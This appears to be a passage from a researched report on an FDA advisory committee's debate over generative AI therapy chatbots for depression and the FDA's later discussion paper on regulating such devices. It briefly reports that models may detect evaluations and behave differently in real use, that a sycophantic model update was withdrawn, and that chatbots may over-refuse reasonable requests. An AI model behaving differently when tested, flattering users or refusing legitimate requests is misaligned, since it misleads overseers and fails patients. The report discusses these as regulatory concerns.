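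The FDA had asked whether tests of the software could replace some clinical evidence. Ho thought they should only complement it. She favoured using simulated patients to test unusual cases, but cautioned that current models can sometimes detect evaluations and may behave differently in real use. Jackson said clinical trials were also a problem because a generative chatbot responds differently to each patient. If one patient does not improve, researchers cannot tell whether another patient's conversation would have helped them.

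Maddox worried that the list had grown too long for any product to pass. He suggested collecting some of the more elaborate outcomes after the product was on sale, when a company might have to report them for, for example, 10% of cases each year. Jackson, who had asked for much of the list, also worried about companies with few resources. Neither said which outcomes could wait. The rate of missed crises is a poor candidate, because patients could be harmed before it was known.

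### Monitoring and labels

Liran gave an example of why testing could not end with approval. OpenAI once released a model update that was so sycophantic that the company had to withdraw it. A therapy company that always used the latest version would have passed that change on to its patients. Torous described such a chatbot as two intertwined products, the foundation model and the therapy company's own layer, either of which can change. Dorsey compared it with the antidepressant fluoxetine, saying that after a 12-week trial, patients should still be getting fluoxetine and not something else.

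Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist and health technology executive, wanted makers to track how much patients use the chatbot and how their symptoms respond. She suspected that too little use has no effect, moderate use helps and heavy use may do harm. If she is right, the heavy use that consumer app companies count as success could be a warning sign.

Members also asked who would report harm. According to the briefing paper, manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices must report certain adverse events to the FDA, while clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, the manufacturer might be the only one required to report. Clarkson feared that reports would get stuck before they reached the agency, and Dorsey suggested letting patients file them inside the app.

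Maddox wanted limits on "scope creep", the gradual spread of a device to patients for whom the FDA has not authorised it. Doctors often use drugs and devices this way, but he thought the rule should be stricter for the chatbot, and that anyone who wanted to extend it to new patients should collect data showing that it helped those patients.

Liran's first requirement for the label was a clear statement that the user is talking to AI. Jackson wanted it to also say who may prescribe the chatbot and what overuse can do. Clarkson wanted the label to cover the evidence that the chatbot works, who built it, what happens to the data, and what it costs, including whether users would be charged $20 for pressing the button to reach a human.

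The law firm Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), published five days after the meeting, concluded from the committee's advice that the direction of likely FDA requirements was clear. It advised companies to plan for escalation to a human, trials that begin under supervision, and continuous monitoring. These recommendations cover only the prescription chatbot, the version that committee members found easiest to accept.

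### Over-the-counter sale

The first change removes the prescriber, who would screen the patient, receive reports and stop the treatment. According to the briefing paper, the maker of an over-the-counter device must show that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber. Switching from prescription to over-the-counter sale would probably require a new submission to the FDA.

Goodman said the proposal "would make me very nervous". He would consider it only for mild depression, with a PHQ-9 score below 10, and was not sure a self-reported score could guarantee that the depression was mild. Liran was very uncomfortable with any chatbot treating major depressive disorder without a clinician, because in an emergency it would leave the patient to seek help alone. He was much less worried if an informed clinician monitored its use. Torous shared Liran's earlier worry about token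 oversight and imagined one clinician watching a dashboard for five million patients.

Jackson said she could not answer the question until the FDA defined therapy. Human coaches use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy without claiming to provide it, and she could imagine selling a similar product over the counter as a wellness app. She did not think the technology was ready for automated therapy without a prescription. Torous suggested a disclaimer that the product does not treat a medical condition, like those on dietary supplements. But the stated purpose of the product in the FDA's question is to treat one, so such a disclaimer would contradict it.

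The members kept bringing up clinicians, so McMullen reminded them that the FDA was asking about a true over-the-counter device. He asked what evidence would persuade them. Rutherford asked whether he was just too risk-averse or whether the scenario was "inherently risky". Bhatt told him it was fine to feel that way, but still asked what the members would need.

Rariy wanted the app to verify the diagnosis, perhaps by having the diagnosing clinician set up the software. Clarkson pointed out that relatives might use the same phone, so the maker should show that the chatbot does not harm people without the disorder. In her summary, Bhatt said the over-the-counter version should perform at least as well as one with a human involved, a standard the maker could not meet just by beating a placebo.

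Dorsey set the strictest standard. He wanted proof that the chatbot worked under a clinician's guidance, followed by years of safety data on thousands of people and an "extraordinarily favorable safety profile". He compared it with thermometers and home COVID-19 tests, which millions of people use with hardly any harm. He said hundreds of thousands of people might use the chatbot.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the meeting, shows why he wanted so many participants. Suppose 3,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of seeing no cases, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 1,000. That risk would produce about 300 cases among 300,000 users. With 106 participants, the number who had access to Therabot, the upper bound would be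 about 1 in 36, or more than 8,000 cases among 300,000 users.

These figures are upper limits rather than predictions, and they apply only to the length of the trial. A 12-week study provides little evidence about harm in the second year, which is why Dorsey asked for years of follow-up as well as large numbers of participants. A real trial would also be harder to interpret, because some people with depression attempt suicide whatever treatment they receive. Researchers would need a control group to tell whether the chatbot had changed the number of attempts.

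Dorsey's demand has the same problem that Nicholas Jacobson had raised about detailed product reviews. The maker might replace the model before the data are complete. Near the end of the meeting, Rutherford questioned whether the usual regulatory process was enough for products that change daily or weekly. Torous had suggested that over-the-counter chatbots could send safety data to the FDA in real time. That would help, but he acknowledged that the infrastructure did not exist.

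### Diagnosis without a clinician

In the next version, the user has symptoms of depression but no diagnosis, and the chatbot makes the diagnosis, which adds the risk of treating someone for the wrong illness. Ho was the most open to the idea. She thought a randomised trial showing that the software diagnosed about as well as a human would probably be enough for the diagnostic function, though she added that as a computer scientist she was more comfortable with AI. She had in mind the company Kintsugi, whose chief executive had told the committee that morning about software that screens for depression from a person's voice.

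The psychiatrists disagreed. Liran said that no AI system he knew of could make a diagnosis, because a clinician has to consider many possible explanations, including medical ones. Goodman said that depression has no biological marker and no objective standard for checking a diagnosis. Rariy replied that companies now classify features of the voice as a biomarker, and said she would require a biomarker rather than rely on text.

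Goodman still proposed a trial comparing the software's diagnoses with those of clinicians. But because there is no objective standard, close agreement would show only that the software makes the same judgments as clinicians, including any mistakes. Goodman also wanted the software to ask about other illnesses and would leave out people with suicidal thoughts. His research team was using facial expressions, speech, activity and sleep to track bipolar depression. He said the results were encouraging but would not claim that the method was ready to make a diagnosis, even with all those sensors.

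Dorsey looked for precedents in home testing. People take pregnancy tests and then buy vitamins, or measure their blood pressure and eat less salt. Those tests have a fairly clear answer, but depression does not. He thought the proposal sounded a lot like the practice of medicine. Clarkson raised the risk to society as a whole that affluent people would see clinicians while people without resources would get chatbots.

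The committee hardly discussed the third version, which would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. Time was short, and Bhatt introduced it while members were still talking about the second. Jackson proposed a standard for 10 to 15 years ahead. She wanted several layers of assessment, including medical checks, and data from multiple trials, perhaps collected over ten years. She also suggested controlling its sale like that of the decongestant pseudoephedrine, for which American pharmacists check the buyer's identification.

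According to the minutes, members described the risk of this version as "the highest of all". No member says this in the transcript, although it is a reasonable inference from their other concerns. One argument for treating several conditions together is that many people with depression also have an anxiety disorder. Jacobson had warned the committee earlier that day against regulating these products one diagnosis at a time, but members did not return to his point.

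The two official accounts differ most on over-the-counter use. The minutes call all three over-the-counter versions "significantly higher risk" than the prescription chatbot and state that current AI cannot reliably assess severity or detect suicidal thoughts. The 24-hour summary covers all three in one paragraph and says that members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms. The minutes better reflect the mood of the discussion, even where they attribute one or two members' remarks to the whole committee.

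### Children and adolescents

For patients aged 21 and under, the FDA asked mainly about the prescription version. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) described the members as "lost for words" at times, and the transcript supports this. Rariy remarked on the silence, and Bhatt told the FDA that the committee was "so concerned that we don't know what to say".

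Some members did take positions. Liran would accept prescribing the chatbot to a child, as he would to an adult, if there were some evidence that it was not harmful, because a clinician and the parents would both supervise. Maddox objected to the word "independently" in the FDA's scenario and wanted a professional to accompany any adolescent's use. Rariy wanted child psychiatrists to oversee the design of the product and its trials because children differ from adults in more than size.

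Dorsey asked for longer-term safety data for teenagers than for adults. He said a person changes far more between 14 and 16 than between 40 and 42. A trial lasting a few months could find fewer symptoms and still miss an effect on a teenager's development.

Jackson made the strongest case for access. Some states already give young people free digital tools, sometimes from about age eight, but describe them as help with coping rather than therapy. She had worked in college counselling centres and knew of students who could not get treatment because their parents did not believe in it. For a prescription product, she wanted treatment suited to the child's age, specially trained prescribers and a narrower range of possible answers. The software could also enforce a dose, such as 30 minutes twice a week, by switching itself off.

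These proposals differed on privacy. Liran wanted someone to see summaries or full transcripts of what a child told the chatbot. Clarkson was unsure whether parents should be closely involved or whether a child would benefit more from talking without them. Monitoring could reveal danger, but the teenagers Jackson described might stop using a chatbot if their parents could read the conversations. Sending the records only to the clinician would be a compromise. Bhatt's summary called for the data to go back to clinicians and did not mention parents.

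McMullen asked whether there was an age at which members would feel comfortable treating young people like adults, but nobody proposed one. Maddox said the brain may not mature fully until the mid-twenties and advised the FDA to consult specialists.

The 24-hour summary reports "special considerations" for young people but leaves out the committee's difficulty in answering. The minutes describe "strong discomfort" with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by young people. That fits Rariy's warning against experimenting on children, but the other members said almost nothing about over-the-counter use at these ages. Bhatt asked if anyone wanted to add anything about how to stop wellness products for children from turning into therapy, and no one did.

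## What the FDA did after the meeting

The FDA took written comments on the meeting until 8 December 2025. The California Telehealth Resource Center told clinics that commenting was a rare chance to shape policy. The meeting materials led it to expect that the agency would sort mental health tools by intended use, autonomy and human oversight. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with a roughly similar framework, but it covered generative AI in all types of medical devices. Many in the industry had expected draft guidance instead, according to the law firm Covington's client alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

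### Policy changes and authorisations

By January 2026 the FDA had updated its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that gives recommendations to health professionals. Some of this software is exempt from device regulation. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), exempt software must, among other conditions, support a professional's judgment rather than replace it and let the professional check the basis for each recommendation. A program that suggests treatment options to a psychiatrist might qualify, but a therapy chatbot does not, because it talks to the patient.

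The FDA also revised its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026. The agency still requires authorisation for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but not for one sold for everyday stress.

After the discussion paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. If so, there was still no authorised generative AI device for mental health, as at the time of the meeting. The claim is probably a little too broad. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, describes a 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025 for a product from UpDoc. In that product, a large language model conducts the conversation under a clinician's supervision, while a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

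UpDoc's clearance shows that using a language model does not by itself disqualify a device from the 510(k) pathway, although UpDoc's product is not a therapy chatbot. The maker of a therapy chatbot would find the design hard to copy because it separates the conversation from the medical decision, and in psychotherapy the conversation is the treatment.

### The status of the discussion paper

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is 30 pages long and contains 26 questions for the public. The FDA states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It sets no binding requirements for the evidence companies will need. The agency leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. In its press release, the FDA linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting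 AI medical products to market faster.

The paper does not settle which chatbots are medical devices. The FDA acknowledges that companies now use generative AI in health care for many purposes, some or all of which may lie outside its focus, but Covington pointed out that it does not say which ones. The agency repeats that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The regulatory status of ChatGPT and Character.AI is therefore the same as in November 2025, and the rest of the paper applies only to products that already count as devices.

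### Ranking the risk

The FDA proposes to rank each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the software does, which has four levels: giving information, such as a heart disease risk score, without pushing the user towards a decision; directing an action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care; acting under a clinician's supervision; and acting alone. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

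According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples include advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, which ranks low, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, which ranks high even though it is also only advice. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme with the standard method for assessing medical device risk, which considers how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The more independently the software acts, the less chance anyone has to catch a mistake before it does harm.

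The FDA would judge how directive a chatbot's output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. It may rank functions for patients higher than those for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a bad answer. It would also assess whole conversations, since a chatbot can begin with general information and gradually start telling the user what to do.

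The table places two of the committee's hypothetical chatbots on the axes. It is an illustration, not the FDA's own ranking.

| Chatbot | What the software does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription chatbot for adults with diagnosed major depressive disorder | Directs action, or acts under a clinician's supervision | Severe |
| Over-the-counter chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | Acts alone | Severe |

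Both belong at the severe end because either could miss a suicidal crisis. A prescriber who screens patients can make such a crisis less likely but not less serious.

The other axis is harder to apply. When software tells a patient with chest pain to go to hospital, the patient and the hospital carry out the action. A chatbot that guides a depressed person through a therapy exercise is already delivering the treatment, so it is arguably acting rather than advising. Whether it acts under supervision depends on what the clinician does after writing the prescription. If the clinician only reads a monthly report, no one supervises the conversations as they happen, and the prescription version ranks close to the over-the-counter one. Committee members had the same difficulty with the FDA's scenario, in which a patient used a prescribed chatbot independently.

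Covington noted that the FDA does not state how much evidence it requires for each part of the grid, or how the grid corresponds to the three legal risk classes for devices. A company could therefore agree that its chatbot belongs in the top corner and still not know whether to prepare for De Novo classification or premarket approval.

### Testing software like a physician

The FDA's proposal for premarket review borrows from medical training. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor work. The FDA reasons that nobody can test every possible conversation with a chatbot either. It doubts that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative AI (quoted in Digital Health Insights).

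The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without real patients. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model. The FDA lists ten areas to test, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

Three of the ten concern safety, and all three correspond to failures that witnesses had described to the committee. A device should recognise an emergency and escalate it promptly, without reassuring the user too much. It should stay within its purpose even when a user tries to manipulate it emotionally or a long conversation drifts. It should also admit uncertainty, which the models in Maxime Griot's experiment with flawed exam questions mostly failed to do. The FDA would count errors in both directions, so a chatbot would also fail if it sent every sad user to the emergency department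 or refused reasonable requests. These measures could include the missed-emergency rate that Jessica Jackson requested, along with the false alarm rate needed to interpret it.

Other areas include clinical knowledge, communication, performance across dialects and literacy levels, and consistency when the tester rephrases a question or prolongs the conversation. The experts who grade the answers should be independent of the device maker and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA allows for the grader to be a language model if it meets the same standard of independence. That would make frequent testing much cheaper. But if the grader tends to miss the same veiled hints of suicide as the chatbot, it could pass a dangerous reply, so human clinicians would have to check a sample of its grades.

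The second stage is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on records of real patients' past inputs;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care but nobody acts on its output;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- clinicians' judgments of how the device handled real cases;
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

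The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. Among the less demanding methods, old transcripts and shadow deployment can test a therapy chatbot's individual replies. But they cannot show how a conversation would have gone if the patient had read those replies, because each reply affects what the patient writes next. Actors can respond to the chatbot, but they do not have depression, so their recovery cannot be measured.

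When there is no single correct output, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". But a chatbot could write replies that a panel of psychologists would approve of and still leave its users as depressed as before. Committee members mostly wanted to know whether patients got better and whether they improved more than people using a simpler product, which only the prospective study can show.

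Lenz made a more basic criticism. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do, and both require the maker to decide in advance what counts as a pass. The FDA does not discuss how to do this for a product whose outputs vary. This gap matters in therapy because competent therapists can disagree about the right reply to the same patient.

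The analogy with physicians is also limited because every copy of a chatbot has the same blind spots, whereas one doctor's blind spots harm only that doctor's patients. A pass mark acceptable for one doctor might therefore be too low for software with a million users.

### Monitoring in exchange for uncertainty

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. The FDA mentions that the maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and either could look for drift. It also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervising.

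Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours the exchange. A premarket study examines one version of a product in one group of people, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the version patients are using and can reveal unpredicted failures. Innolitics sells services to companies that would save money this way, but its argument is good for products that change often. Nicholas Jacobson had told the committee much the same about Therabot.

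Michael Abrams of Public Citizen had warned the committee against relying on studies done after a device goes on sale. The FDA's guidance on benefits and risks already allows data collected after sale to resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz also thought the monitoring proposals, unlike most of the premarket ones, might require new legal powers.

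Whether the exchange is reasonable depends on what is uncertain. A maker can find out after launch whether its chatbot improves depression scores by four points or six without much harm to anyone. But if it waits until then to learn how often the chatbot misses a suicidal crisis, patients may be harmed in the meantime. The guidance that Lenz cited concerned effectiveness, where waiting is less risky.

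Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling. Suppose a chatbot mishandles a crisis in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Clinicians who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one that month. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 30,000. Reviewers could concentrate on conversations that the software flags as risky, but they would miss those in which the software failed to notice the danger.

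The FDA also asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, health care institutions and professional societies. No clinician or institution has to be involved with an over-the-counter chatbot, so the maker would have to do nearly all of the work.

### Changes to the foundation model

The FDA also takes up John Torous's concern that the maker of a therapy chatbot may not control the underlying model. It asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes that the model's developer introduces. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as options. A contract could require notice before an update or let the maker keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. For changes in general, the FDA is considering requirements ranging from a record in the maker's own quality system to advance authorisation. A predetermined change control plan could cover some changes.

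The maker could rerun its original benchmarks on the altered device. This would probably have caught the sycophantic OpenAI update that Omer Liran described, if the benchmarks included users who wanted agreement with something harmful. A benchmark that tested only medical knowledge could have missed it, since a model can become more flattering while its medical knowledge stays the same.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device makers also often lack information about the models they build on. To address this, the FDA has suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission, without necessarily seeing its contents. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc,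 a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compared the developer to a gel capsule maker that may not want to reveal its recipe to drug companies but can disclose it to the regulator.

A file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its guardrails, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that a file would not count as authorisation of the model. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

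Filing is voluntary, which is a weakness because developers have, in the FDA's words, "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI company's business, and a company that families are suing over its chatbot may hesitate to give the government a list of its model's failures. Device makers could pressure developers by choosing models that have a file, but only if enough good models have one.

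### What became of the committee's advice

The paper covers much of what the committee advised, including escalation to human help, monitoring for drift, simulated patients and checks on the foundation model. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the November 2025 meeting, since members had already raised drift and foundation models in 2024. Covington describes the paper as a follow-up to both of the committee's meetings, while Innolitics reports that the FDA cites the 2024 meeting as the paper's origin.

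The ten areas for testing reflect less of the advice that was specific to mental health. None is devoted to emotional dependence or to the isolation that Liran had wanted researchers to look for. The closest are emotional manipulation, coercive language and users' tendency to trust a machine too much, but a chatbot could do well on all three while a lonely user gradually stopped seeing friends. That kind of harm develops over months, so a test made up of conversations is unlikely to detect it.

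Children have no heading of their own, though they could come under special populations and subgroups, and they were the patients who left the committee almost speechless. The detailed accounts by Arnold & Porter, Covington and Innolitics also describe no separate discussion of psychotherapy or over-the-counter sale. A general framework was bound to omit some of this, but a company planning a therapy chatbot now has to work from a paper that barely deals with its product and a summary of a meeting where the committee did not vote.

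### The comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association had made a similar request at the 2025 meeting. The argument is convincing for faults in the software, which a prescriber cannot inspect, but less so for the choice of patient, because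 a developer cannot stop a doctor from prescribing a depression chatbot to someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The American Medical Association (AMA) also called for oversight proportionate to risk, to protect patients while still supporting innovation.

The main business comment was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers, health systems and developers of foundation models, supported the two axes but wanted the FDA to refine them. It warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. It also asked the agency to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, the framework will cover a general-purpose chatbot only if the agency first decides that the chatbot is a device.

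In an earlier FDA consultation on the performance of AI devices, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed opposed universal requirements for monitoring after sale and preferred to rely on existing quality rules, applied according to risk, Healthcare Dive reported. Companies may therefore be keener on lighter premarket review than on the monitoring that is supposed to compensate for it.

Before the comment period ended, some lawyers questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, which also reported concerns about possible confusion among regulators. U.S. states license doctors and therapists, while the FDA reviews products. A test modelled on medical licensing brings these roles closer together. Ray Dorsey had similarly said that a chatbot that diagnoses depression sounded a lot like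 the practice of medicine.

The objection is weak as a claim that the FDA cannot review such software at all, because software intended to treat a disease is a device even if a human professional could do the same work, and the agency has already authorised computerised behavioural therapy. It is stronger if FDA authorisation is supposed to work like a licence to practise. The maker of an autonomous therapy chatbot could win authorisation and still face a legal fight over selling it in Illinois, because of that state's law on AI therapy.

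A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA would use what it learned to develop future guidance, which Covington thought could take several months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, it authorised individual products, including some with change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had clarified its power to authorise such plans. If generative AI follows the same course, the first company to seek authorisation for a therapy chatbot may influence the standard of evidence more than any of the comments.
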